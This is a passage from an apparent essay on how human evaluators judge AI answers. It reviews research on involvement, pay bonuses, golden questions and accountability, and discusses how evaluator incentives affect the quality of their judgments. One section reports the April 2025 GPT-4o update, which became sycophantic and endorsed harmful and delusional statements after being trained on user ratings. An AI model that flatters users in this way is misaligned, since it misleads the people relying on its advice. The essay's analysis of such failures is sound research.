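| Kind of involvement | Effect on agreement with strong arguments | Effect on agreement with weak arguments | Change in the gap |
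|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-relevant | +0.31 | −0.26 | +0.57 |
| Value-relevant | −0.28 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Impression-relevant | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

Only outcome-relevant involvement had the effect that the elaboration likelihood model predicts, with agreement rising for good arguments and falling for bad ones.

Value-relevant involvement made people resist both strong and weak arguments. In signal detection terms, they mostly adopted a stricter criterion. An evaluator with strong convictions about abortion might well catch a bad argument for the other side, but she would also be inclined to mark down a good one.

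The 0.30 in the last column suggests some gain in discernment as well, but I wouldn't rely on it. Each of the 15 value-relevant studies supplied a single result, so the strong and weak messages come from different experiments on different topics. Most of those studies also sorted people by opinions they already held instead of assigning them to conditions. The stubbornness may therefore come partly from knowing more about the subject or being surer of their position, as Johnson and Eagly say.

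Impression-relevant involvement lowered agreement with strong and weak arguments by the same small amount, so it did not make people better at telling them apart. The estimate comes from only five studies. Johnson and Eagly suggest that people who expect to explain themselves to strangers look for a moderate position that is easy to defend, and that neither very good nor very bad arguments move them far from it. In one of the five studies, the effect disappeared when the researcher cancelled the expected discussion, which suggests that people had changed what they said more than what they thought.

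Another of the five was a larger experiment by Chaiken, with about 180 students at the University of Massachusetts. All expected to return for an interview and a group discussion. Some read a message on the topic they would be discussing, and the others read one on a different topic. Students who expected to discuss the message's topic spent longer reading and remembered more of the arguments (2.4 against 2.0 on average). Six arguments persuaded them more than two did, while the speaker's likability made no reliable difference. The other students were persuaded more by a likable speaker, while the number of arguments made no reliable difference.

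Chaiken's study is weaker evidence than is often claimed that people with something at stake attend to arguments and people without it attend to the speaker. She found a reliable effect in one group and not in the other, but the difference between the two groups was not reliable (p = 0.24 for the number of arguments and 0.25 for likability).

A telephone survey about ten days later gave a more solid result. An interviewer asked for the students' opinions again under another pretext. Among students who had not expected to discuss the topic and had heard a likable speaker, the change in opinion had shrunk from 2.6 points to 1.7. Among those who had expected a discussion, the change had lasted.

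### Whether other researchers find the same effect

Johnson and Eagly noticed that, among the outcome-relevant studies, the predicted pattern came mostly from one set of researchers. Petty, Cacioppo and Michael Leippe had all earned their doctorates at Ohio State University in the late 1970s, and Leippe's study with Roger Elkin produced the largest effects of all. Johnson and Eagly grouped these researchers' studies separately from everyone else's.

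In the Ohio State group, relevance raised agreement with strong arguments by 0.56 and lowered agreement with weak ones by 0.58, so the gap between them grew by 1.14. In the other group the figures were 0.14 and 0.01, both too small to distinguish from zero, and the gap grew by 0.13. Moving Leippe and Elkin's study to the other group or leaving it out made hardly any difference.

That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on the effect, and Johnson and Eagly could not explain it. Undergraduates who rated the arguments did not find the Ohio State researchers' more extreme. Those researchers may have been better at convincing students that the issue mattered, but 8 of the 20 outcome-relevant studies had no check on whether students believed this. They may also have been less willing to publish weak results, while researchers with no attachment to the theory published theirs. The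 difference may be exaggerated, however, because Johnson and Eagly drew the line between the groups after seeing the results. The sceptical group also provided only nine results for strong arguments and six for weak ones.

Even in the pooled figures, the effect of relevance was less consistent for weak arguments than for strong ones. Johnson and Eagly had to remove 4 of 17 results for weak arguments before the rest agreed with one another, but only 1 of 18 for strong arguments. They suggest that a strong argument gives an attentive reader a reason to change her mind, while from a weak one she learns only that this particular case failed. She may then suspend judgment until she sees a better argument, and end up agreeing about as much as someone who barely read the weak one. If they're right, relevance will be better at getting sound answers accepted than at getting unsound ones rejected.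 The problem may be smaller in AI feedback than in experiments on opinions, because an evaluator who has to give a verdict can't wait for a better argument.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of issues. Of the 20 outcome-relevant studies, 16 were about college issues, and 11 of those were about the comprehensive exam.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990, defending a single concept of involvement. In their view, personal relevance of any kind makes people think more, and other factors affect whether that thinking is biased. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* had already included biased thinking in one of its seven postulates. People who care about abortion, for example, have usually held an opinion for years and have arguments ready to defend it. Petty and Cacioppo attributed the bias to this knowledge and these settled opinions, so they saw no need for a separate kind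 of involvement.

Johnson and Eagly anticipated this answer and accepted that it might be true, but thought it premature because nobody had tested its assumptions. Their own data can't settle the matter, because nine of the 15 value-relevant studies used topics that people knew a great deal about, while none of the 20 outcome-relevant studies did.

If values cause the bias, a developer could avoid it by not appealing to personal relevance on moral and political questions. But if prior knowledge and settled opinions cause it, the bias could also arise on a question about databases, when the evaluator decided long ago which kind is best.

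*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation that Eagly supervised, reports two experiments in which relevance widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, but only among people who knew little about the topic. One experiment measured knowledge by self-report and the other manipulated it, so the result doesn't depend on other differences between people who know a lot and people who know little. This fits the suspicion that relevance works best on opinions that are still forming. The implication for an expert evaluator is less clear, because she may have firm views about her field but none yet about the answer she is evaluating.

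Researchers with no interest in defending the theory have also found the effect. In Kruglanski and Thompson's experiment with the educator's letter, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments was much wider among students who might soon have to sit the exam. The Dutch students' failure to notice logical flaws in arguments for an oral exam is a small counterexample.

Evidence from outside universities is scarcer. In *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, Verplanken (1991) gave adults of various ages and educational backgrounds a message about the risks of generating electricity from coal. Highly credible sources were more persuasive than less credible ones only among people who were unlikely to think hard about the message. But he used both involvement and need for cognition to classify who was likely to think hard, so his results can't show how much relevance contributed.

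## Giving evaluators a stake in being right

A student who may have to sit an exam has a personal reason to examine the arguments for it. Someone hired to rate AI answers usually has no such reason. She may spend a morning judging advice on a stranger's visa application and a program she will never run, and nothing happens to her if she picks the wrong answer. A developer can't give her a personal need for the visa, but it can pay her for being right or tell her what her ratings are for. It can also ask the person who wanted the visa to rate the advice instead.

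### Paying for correct judgments

A bonus for accuracy gives an evaluator a kind of outcome-relevant involvement, because it makes her care whether her verdict on the visa is correct, even though she still doesn't care about the visa.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether money makes people check an AI's suggestions. They recruited 114 people online to find the way out of 16 large mazes, each with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit for every maze and was wrong on four of them. A correct answer earned one cent for half of the mazes and 50 cents for the other half.

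People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the bonus was fifty times as large, but seeing the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze seems to have helped more. Half of the participants saw the route, and this reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 2.47 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, compared with 0.93 for the higher bonus.

The line helped because a wrong suggestion always came with a route that went through a wall, which anyone can spot by following the line. In another of their experiments, the AI gave the route in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze, and people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong suggestion.

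Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a weighing of costs and benefits. People can either accept the AI's suggestion, which takes no effort, or work on the problem themselves. A bonus makes the work more rewarding, and a clear explanation makes it less tiring. A rough version of this idea, which leaves out every motive except money, is that checking pays when

*b* × *w* × *k* > *c*

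where *b* is the bonus for a correct verdict, *w* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *k* is the chance that checking a wrong answer reveals the error and leads to the right verdict, and *c* is what the effort of checking is worth to the evaluator. In the maze experiment, *w* was a quarter. If checking always worked, it was worth 12.5 cents per maze at the higher bonus and a quarter of a cent at the lower one.

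The formula shows two problems. If checking can't reveal the error, *k* is zero, and no bonus makes checking worthwhile. And *w* falls as AI systems improve. If only one answer in 50 were wrong, the same 50-cent bonus would make checking worth one cent. An evaluator who stops checking a system that is nearly always right may be responding sensibly to her pay.

A bonus may not bring the same benefit in ordinary rating work. Each participant experienced both rates, so 50 cents may have felt generous mainly by comparison with one cent. An evaluator on a steady rate has no such comparison. The researchers' hypothesis about pay also concerned only the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, which would also fall if people became more suspicious of every suggestion. Most of the suggestions were right, so greater suspicion would have lost participants money, but that doesn't show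 whether they became more suspicious.

### More effort without more accuracy

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a bonus much larger than fifty cents would work better. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi standard trick questions from psychology. Every student first answered two questions for a flat fee. The researchers then randomly assigned each session a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The median student lived on about $100 a month, so the larger bonus was worth more than a month's spending.

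The table compares the students who could win $130 with those who could win $1.30.

| Task | Increase in time spent | Correct at $1.30 | Change in share correct at $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +10 points |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 47% | 11% | −3 points |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 52% | 25% | +8 points |
| Testing a rule about coloured cards | 30% | 19% | −5 points |
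| Testing a rule about drinking age | 28% | 59% | +3 points |

The students worked longer on every task, but only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically reliable. On a sixth task, students saw an arbitrary number before estimating quantities, and their estimates shifted towards that number by about the same amount under either bonus.

A second look helps most on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of its problems, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 first. Anyone who checks will find that the bat would then cost 110 and the pair 120, so 10 must be wrong, and the correct answer, 5, is then easy to find.

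One of the questions about base rates concerns breast cancer screening. One per cent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer? Someone who answers 80% can reread the question for ten minutes without seeing the mistake, because that figure appears in the question. To see it, they have to think of imagining 1,000 women, and nothing in their answer prompts them to do this. About 8 of the 1,000 have cancer and test positive, while about 95 test positive without having it, so the answer is about 8 in 103, or 7.8%.

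Enke and colleagues similarly say that solving these problems depends more on looking at them the right way than on effort. Across the tasks, an extra minute was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. This is a correlation, and differences in students' ability or motivation may explain some of it.

The result is firmer for some tasks than for others. For the two abstract tasks, base rates given as percentages and the coloured cards, the data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points. But for base rates given as numbers of people, the data are compatible with a gain of up to 18 points, and the researchers couldn't show that the effect was any smaller than on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Large bonuses might therefore help somewhat when a problem comes in a form that people find natural, but they didn't come close to eliminating the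 errors.

Experts expected the bonuses to improve accuracy more than they did. The researchers gave 68 economists and Harvard students the results without a bonus and asked them to predict the rest. On average, they predicted that accuracy would rise by a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one. A developer who shares that intuition could easily spend a lot of money on longer working hours and get the same verdicts. Asking the evaluators wouldn't reveal the problem, because the confidence of the students in the experiment hardly changed with the size of the bonus.

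Some errors in AI answers resemble the bat and ball problem. An evaluator can open a cited report and see that it doesn't contain the quoted figure, or run a program on an unusual input and watch it crash. A bonus could plausibly get her to make these checks. Other errors resemble the cancer question, such as a statistical argument that ignores how rare something is, or legal advice that omits the one exception that matters. The Dutch students who overlooked the switch from lectures to tutorials had this kind of difficulty, and money would probably not have helped them. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment already had a bonus for correct judgments and were still misled.

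### Which judgments to pay for

A developer can pay evaluators for accuracy only if it knows which judgments are accurate, and if it knew that for every answer, it wouldn't need evaluators. Researchers have long looked for ways around this. An experiment published in 2011 compared social and financial incentives for people hired online to analyse content. Workers did better than chance overall, though results depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. They were more accurate when the researchers both asked them to think about how their peers would respond and offered a financial incentive.

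Thinking about their peers may well make people more careful, but paying evaluators to agree with their peers is risky when a wrong answer is persuasive. An evaluator who recognizes the error but expects most others to miss it would have to vote with them to get her bonus.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring whether people who compare pairs of AI answers are consistent with themselves, and basing their pay on that. Companies often have experts review a sample of the comparisons, but the researchers point out that disagreeing with an expert doesn't prove carelessness, because two careful people can prefer different answers. The quality of the finished AI system doesn't show how well one person worked either, because its training combines many people's judgments.

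Their model of an evaluator shows what this method can and can't detect. She treats a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If *p* is the probability that a careful evaluator prefers answer A, then

probability that she chooses A = η*p* + (1 − η)/2.

Suppose 80% of careful people prefer A, and an evaluator is careful with 60% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. She will choose A 68% of the time. Paying her to raise η, the share of pairs she judges carefully, moves that figure towards 80%, which is an improvement if A is the better answer.

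But if A is the persuasive wrong answer, paying her to be careful makes her choose it more often. The model defines the ideal choice as whatever careful people prefer, so it treats bad judgment only as noise and has no term for an error that everyone makes in the same direction. An evaluator who always picks the more confident-sounding answer is perfectly consistent and would collect her bonus every time.

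The other common method is to hide "golden questions", whose answers the company already knows, among the ordinary ones. Scoring people on these questions is a form of accountability, but it also lets the company reward correct answers with money. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a scheme that pays everyone a basic wage and gives a bonus to those who do well enough on the golden questions.

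Adding golden questions improves such a test only slowly, because evaluators adjust their effort to its length. An evaluator who works well above the pass mark is almost certain to get the bonus on a long test, so she can ease off until she is only just safe. As the test gets longer, her best level of effort moves closer to the mark. The uncertainty about whether a properly diligent evaluator gets her bonus therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions. If her effort stayed fixed, it would fall exponentially. The company also has to set the pass mark at the standard it wants, because the bonus gives people no reason to do better than that.

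The researchers then compared two types of hidden question with 90 people recruited online. One type was an ordinary-looking pair of answers with a clear winner. The other contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. People who got every hidden question right were also more accurate than the others on the rest of the task, and the gap was larger with the ordinary-looking pairs. So these pairs are better for identifying good evaluators. The experiment doesn't show that a bonus turns anyone into a good evaluator, because it had no comparison group without one.

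I also worry about what the method of choosing golden questions leaves out. To find pairs with a clear winner, the researchers selected those on which an existing reward model was most confident. On most of the datasets they examined, the answer it scored higher matched the human label more than 90% of the time among the most confident tenth of pairs. This is a sensible way to test whether evaluators are paying attention. But pairs on which nearly everyone agrees will seldom contain an error that is hard to see, so an evaluator could pass without being able to catch one. The reward model may also be confident in a wrong answer if it's a kind that people regularly fall for. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the selected questions, which would help if the experts can check the facts and don't just give another opinion.

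### Telling people what the work is for

Explaining to evaluators why their work matters costs less than offering them money. A company could tell them that millions of people will rely on the system they are helping to train, or that a wrong medical answer could hurt someone, and hope that they read more closely.

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested this idea on 2,471 workers in the United States and India who didn't know they were in an experiment. The workers found the job on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The job was to click the centre of each of 90 cells in a medical image. The first image paid ten cents, the next nine, and so on down to two cents, and workers could stop whenever they liked.

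One group watched a training video that thanked them and explained that researchers needed help to identify tumour cells. Another group learned nothing about the purpose and marked "objects of interest". The last group also marked "objects of interest", but read that nobody would record their work.

| Result | Told it helps cancer researchers | Told nothing | Told the work will be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
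| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Share of cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Meaning clearly increased how much work people did. Workers who knew about the cancer research were more likely to start, and more likely to continue as the pay fell.

The last row counts every worker equally, however many images they labelled, so the rise in quality it shows may be misleading. When Chandler and Kapelner analysed the results by image instead, the explanation raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Part of the reason may be that accuracy was about 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth, perhaps because the people who did that many were rushing. With the explanation, accuracy was 3.9 points higher in the United States and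 3.1 points lower in India, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero before the researchers adjusted for other factors. After the adjustment, the American result just reached statistical significance.

Workers who heard about cancer research rated the task's meaningfulness at 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who heard nothing. So the explanation did convince them that the work mattered, and they did more of it, but not reliably better. Extra care should help with clicking on the centre of a cell, since the cell is in plain view. It's hard to see why the same message would help an evaluator more when the task is to find a hidden flaw in an argument.

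Telling workers that their work would be thrown away lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. The true effect may be larger, because more people in that group left without completing an image, and those who left would probably have been careless. A loss of meaning may not be the main reason for the drop, since the group rated the work almost as meaningful as workers who had been told nothing did (3.4 against 3.5). Chandler and Kapelner offer the simpler explanation that people who know nobody will check their work have no reason to be precise.

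Evaluators of AI answers seldom learn what happens to their ratings, and some may suspect that nobody looks at them. Correcting that impression would take little effort. A speech about the importance of the mission may also be worthwhile if a company needs more ratings or wants people to stay in the job, but this experiment gives no good reason to expect that it will help them notice more errors.

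### Letting people rate answers to their own questions

The people with the strongest personal stake in an AI's answer are the users who asked for it, and they also rate answers without pay. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, lets users give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and about 500 million people were using it each week in the spring of 2025.

On 24 and 25 April of that year, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon found the updated model absurdly agreeable. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published two explanations.

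In its first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more specific. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal in training. OpenAI judged that this signal and the other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also judged that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

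OpenAI's account doesn't establish that user ratings caused the episode, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its account an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings. Still, OpenAI had good reason to want honest answers, and when it put user ratings into training, it got a more flattering model and thought the ratings had contributed.

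Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users in an A/B test. The users who had the new version seemed to like it. The company's standard automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the A/B and automated test results over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

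An A/B test of this sort was unlikely to catch the problem, because if users reward flattery during training, other users will approve of the result for the same reason. The experts had less of a stake than the users. They weren't testing the model to get advice about their own marriages or business plans, which may have made it easier for them to notice the flattery.

A personal stake made students with an exam ahead of them better judges because they wanted to find out whether the exam was a good idea. It can make users worse judges because they often want a particular answer. Suppose someone has already told her friends that she is leaving her job to open a bakery, and she asks a chatbot to look over the plan. She wants to know whether the bakery will survive, but she also wants to hear that it will. The chatbot can tell her so before she clicks thumbs up or down, but she can't find out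 by then whether it's true. Like the worried parents in Petty and Cacioppo's example, she may think hard about the answer and still mostly find reasons to like it.

Not every question is like this. A programmer who asks why his code crashes doesn't want to be told that it works, and he finds out within a minute whether the suggested fix does. His thumbs-down is probably quite informative, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings become less informative as users have more to gain from a pleasant answer and have to wait longer to learn the truth. The baker may need two years to learn it. Someone who asks an idle question about medieval history may never find out, and will remain satisfied with a wrong answer.

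That last case is also a problem for one of OpenAI's remedies, which was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A later rating is better informed than the first only if events have corrected the user's opinion in the meantime.

Another problem is that users mostly ask about things they don't know, which makes the answers harder to judge. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, participants who knew the topic or trusted chatbots were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was right. Those who thought the question was difficult for a chatbot tended to reject its correct answer. The effect was large, and it suggests that people have a poor sense of when a chatbot is likely to be wrong.

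These results cover only cases in which the chatbot was right, where trust is bound to look like good judgment. The same trust could just as easily lead someone to accept a wrong answer, as a more lenient criterion would. The participants were also scored on whether they reached the correct answer, whereas a user giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can reward whatever she likes.

None of this evidence compares users' ratings of answers to their own questions with an independent check of whether those answers were correct. To make this comparison, a company could take a random sample of rated conversations that contain a checkable claim and have specialists verify the claim without seeing the rating. The share of correct answers that received a thumbs-up would give H, and the share of incorrect answers that received one would give F. Asking hired evaluators to rate the same conversations would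 then show whether users who care about the answer judge it any better than evaluators with no personal interest in it.

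## Making people answer for their judgments: to whom and when

An evaluator who will never need the visa may still care about having to defend her verdict on it. Accountability works through that concern, and it is easy to set up. In most of the experiments below, researchers changed how people thought by telling them, in a few sentences, that they would later have to explain their judgments to someone.

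Accountability can change people's thinking in different directions, depending on the instructions they are given. Johnson and Eagly found that, on average, impression-relevant involvement did not help people tell strong arguments from weak ones, but that average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers define accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences. They write about intelligence analysts, who may answer to a superior or an equal, to someone whose opinion they know or can only guess, and to someone who tolerates dissent or doesn't. Tetlock, a psychologist who ran many of the best-known experiments on accountability, told the journalist Julie Beck in 2017 that most forms of it do not improve judgment and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted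 forms" do.

### An audience with known or unknown views

In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Tetlock asked people for their thoughts and positions on controversial issues. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their positions to a liberal, to a conservative, or to someone whose views they didn't know. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a chapter in which Tetlock reviewed this early work, describes the results. People who expected to face a liberal or a conservative moved their stated positions towards that person's and didn't think in more complex ways. People who didn't know their audience's views kept their positions but thought in more complex ways.

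Tetlock explains both results by people's wish to save effort. Someone who knows what her boss thinks can simply agree with him and have little to justify, a shortcut Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. If she doesn't know his view, she has to imagine the objections he might raise from either side and check whether she can answer them. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism, and it is roughly what a developer would want from an evaluator.

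"More complex" here means higher in integrative complexity, which trained scorers grade from 1 to 7 by reading what people have written. The grade depends on whether the writer sees more than one side of a question (differentiation) and connects those sides (integration). *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) gives examples from people writing about the death penalty. One who called it barbaric, and couldn't see why anyone found this hard to understand, scored 1. Another, who thought some crimes called for it but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3. A third explained why victims and criminals would see the matter differently, then supported the penalty only where guilt was certain and the crime especially vicious. This response scored 5, and nobody in the study reached 7.

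The grade does not depend on which position a writer takes or whether the writer is right. Suppose a program crashes. An evaluator who wrote that it was tidy but slow, and that its value depended on how often people would run it, would score higher than one who wrote that it crashed, even though the second, simpler comment is better.

In some tasks, though, people who thought in more complex ways judged better. Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test. Accountable people predicted more accurately and judged their own accuracy more realistically, and both gains seemed to come from their more complex thinking. According to Tetlock and colleagues, stressing a task's importance can make overconfidence worse, so accountability is more than a way of telling people that their work matters.

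An evaluator usually knows something about the person she answers to. Tetlock remarked in the interview with Beck that junior staff usually answer to senior staff and have plenty of time to learn what their seniors like. *Do the Right Thing* reports a similar effect among staff from several agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to those they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An evaluator who has noticed that her reviewer likes long answers, or that the company badly wants its new model to do well, can likewise favor the judgment they would accept.

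She may also know which mistakes her reviewer minds most. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and the others set their thresholds elsewhere, because each has a different idea of what the job requires. Similarly, if reviewers complain only about errors that slipped through, people evaluating AI answers will probably reject more of them, both correct and incorrect. That would change their criterion, c, but not their sensitivity, d′.

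### Before or after the evidence

In another 1983 experiment, reported in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Tetlock had 72 people act as jurors. He varied the order in which they read the evidence for and against a murder suspect.

The order of the evidence affected the verdicts of people who didn't expect to have to justify them, even though everyone ended up with the same evidence. What they read first influenced how they interpreted the rest, which psychologists call a primacy effect. The effect disappeared among people who knew before they started reading that they would have to justify their verdict, and they also remembered more of the evidence. Telling people after they had read the evidence brought no such benefit.

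A juror who is told only after seeing the evidence that she must justify her judgment has already decided what the evidence means. She can't reread the alibi as if she hadn't yet concluded that the suspect was lying, so all she can do is justify that conclusion. Similarly, an evaluator won over by a confident opening paragraph could check the calculation that follows less carefully.

A more recent study, *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, adapted the murder trial for professional regulators in the Netherlands. In its version, a semipublic organization had gone bankrupt and its chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them pointing to guilt, with limited time and no chance to take notes or look back. In the first two samples, one of students and one of regulators, some participants read that others would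 assess their judgments, but this made no difference. When the researchers talked to participants afterwards, some turned out to have missed or disregarded the message.

The researchers tried again with 85 judges and other legal professionals, this time telling some of them that they would have to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors at the workshop. These participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes about it than those who expected no such conversation. However, they were no more likely to weigh the evidence on both sides in a connected argument rather than list points. A brief mention in a company's guidelines that it may audit ratings probably has little effect.

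The order of the evidence mattered in this study too, but in the opposite direction. Students and regulators who read the incriminating evidence last judged the executive more harshly. Tetlock's jurors had spent two minutes thinking before recalling the evidence, whereas these participants gave their judgments straight away, with the last items still fresh. Expertise evidently doesn't protect people from this effect, since the regulators made about half as many factual mistakes as the students but were swayed at least as much by the order.

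Accountability that comes too late can also do harm. People who must answer for a past decision that turned out badly tend to look for reasons why it was right. Fox and Staw (1979) studied decision makers who had backed a failing policy. Those who had insecure jobs and had to answer to a sceptical board were the most likely to commit more resources to it. An evaluator on a short contract who hears on Friday that someone will go through her week's ratings is in much the same position.

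### Conformity, self-criticism and defence

By the late 1980s, experiments had found that accountability could make people conform, think harder or become defensive. Tetlock and colleagues proposed that each response occurs in a different situation, and tested this in a single experiment. They predicted that people who hadn't yet committed themselves would conform if they knew the audience's views, and would criticise their own position in advance if they didn't know them. People who had already taken a position would defend it.

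In the experiment, 325 participants gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. One group learned that their answers were confidential and would go to researchers at another institution. The other three groups learned that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. One of these groups knew nothing about this person, one knew that he or she held consistently liberal views, and one knew that he or she held consistently conservative views.

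Half the participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on each issue before they stated their positions, and the other half wrote down their thoughts afterwards. In the table, complexity and position are both scored from 1 to 7, with higher position scores being more liberal.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
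|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

All three responses appeared. People who wrote their thoughts before stating a position moved about 0.7 points towards a liberal audience and 0.4 towards a conservative one. The participants were mostly liberal, which may have made them less willing to move right. Those with an unknown audience hardly moved, and wrote the most complex thoughts of any group. But among people who had already stated a position, those who had to answer for it wrote simpler thoughts than those who didn't, whoever the audience was, though the difference was borderline with a conservative audience.

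These effects are smaller than the labels suggest. The most self-critical group averaged 2.05, below the 3 given to writers who plainly show that the question has two sides. The issues had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether anyone judged better.

The experiment shows that early warning is not enough. The people who stated their positions first also knew from the start that they would have to justify them, but they had no chance to set out their thoughts before committing themselves. A rating form that asks for a score and then an explanation puts an evaluator in the same position, and her explanation may be little more than a defence of that score. Asking for the explanation first would be an easy change, but the experiment doesn't prove that it would improve the score, because the thoughts people list after taking a position can't show how hard they thought before taking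 it.

People who stated their positions first did not reliably move towards their audience's view. Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity to be a reflex, which should have moved people whether or not they had time to think. The shift towards the audience also became smaller when the researchers adjusted for how many liberal and conservative thoughts people had listed. It seems that people tried to see the issue as their audience would and partly persuaded themselves.

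This is harder to fix than flattery. Anonymous ratings could reveal an evaluator's real opinion if she is only pretending to agree with her supervisor. But after five minutes of thinking of reasons why the supervisor would be right, she may have come to agree and give the same rating anonymously.

Accountable participants also felt more nervous than the others (4.30 versus 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and less comfortable with the experiment, but they liked it more and had more fun. Personality made little difference overall. Dogmatic people wrote somewhat simpler thoughts, but accountability did not make them especially defensive, and socially anxious people were no quicker to conform than others.

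### More thought about things that don't matter

If you knew only that a student called Robert studies 31 hours a week, you would probably guess that his grades are well above average. Suppose you then learned that he is cheerful, plays tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and has never dated anyone for longer than two months. None of this should change your guess, but most people's guesses move back towards the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, because useless information waters down the useful kind.

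Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, suspected that accountability would make people rely more on irrelevant information, because someone who expects to justify a prediction tries to take everything into account. They gave 160 undergraduates descriptions of Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and told half of them beforehand that they would have to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview. In a pretest, at least 80% of people had judged each irrelevant fact useless for predicting grades. The instructions also said that the information might not be useful, and that anyone who thought so should predict the average grade of 3.0.

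The table shows how far the predictions were from that average, in grade points.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant facts cut unaccountable students' predictions by a little under half and accountable students' predictions by more than four-fifths. Caution alone doesn't explain the difference, because accountable students made predictions as bold as the others' when they knew only the study hours, and bolder ones when they had further good reasons for a bold prediction.

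The middle two rows are the most worrying for AI feedback. The facts pointing the other way were real evidence. For example, the hard-working Robert found most of his courses boring. When predicting his grades, unaccountable students gave such facts noticeably more weight than irrelevant ones, such as his playing tennis, while accountable students gave both kinds almost the same weight. Each figure comes from only 20 students, but the pattern recurred when the same students estimated how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient abused his child. Irrelevant facts, such as a skiing injury and a liking for jokes, moved predictions towards the midpoint by 0.9 points among unaccountable students and by 2.1 among accountable ones.

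The accountable students' written thoughts help to explain this. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. A third thought that tennis showed he had plenty of energy. Students with more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions when they had irrelevant facts, so complexity, which helped Tetlock and Kim's participants, seems to have hurt these students, though it explained only part of the effect.

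Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to their own interpretation. In ordinary conversation, people assume that what others tell them is relevant. If a researcher gives you four facts about Robert and announces an interview, you can reasonably suppose that the facts matter, and you would look foolish if you had ignored them. The effect might then result more from following this convention than from bad reasoning.

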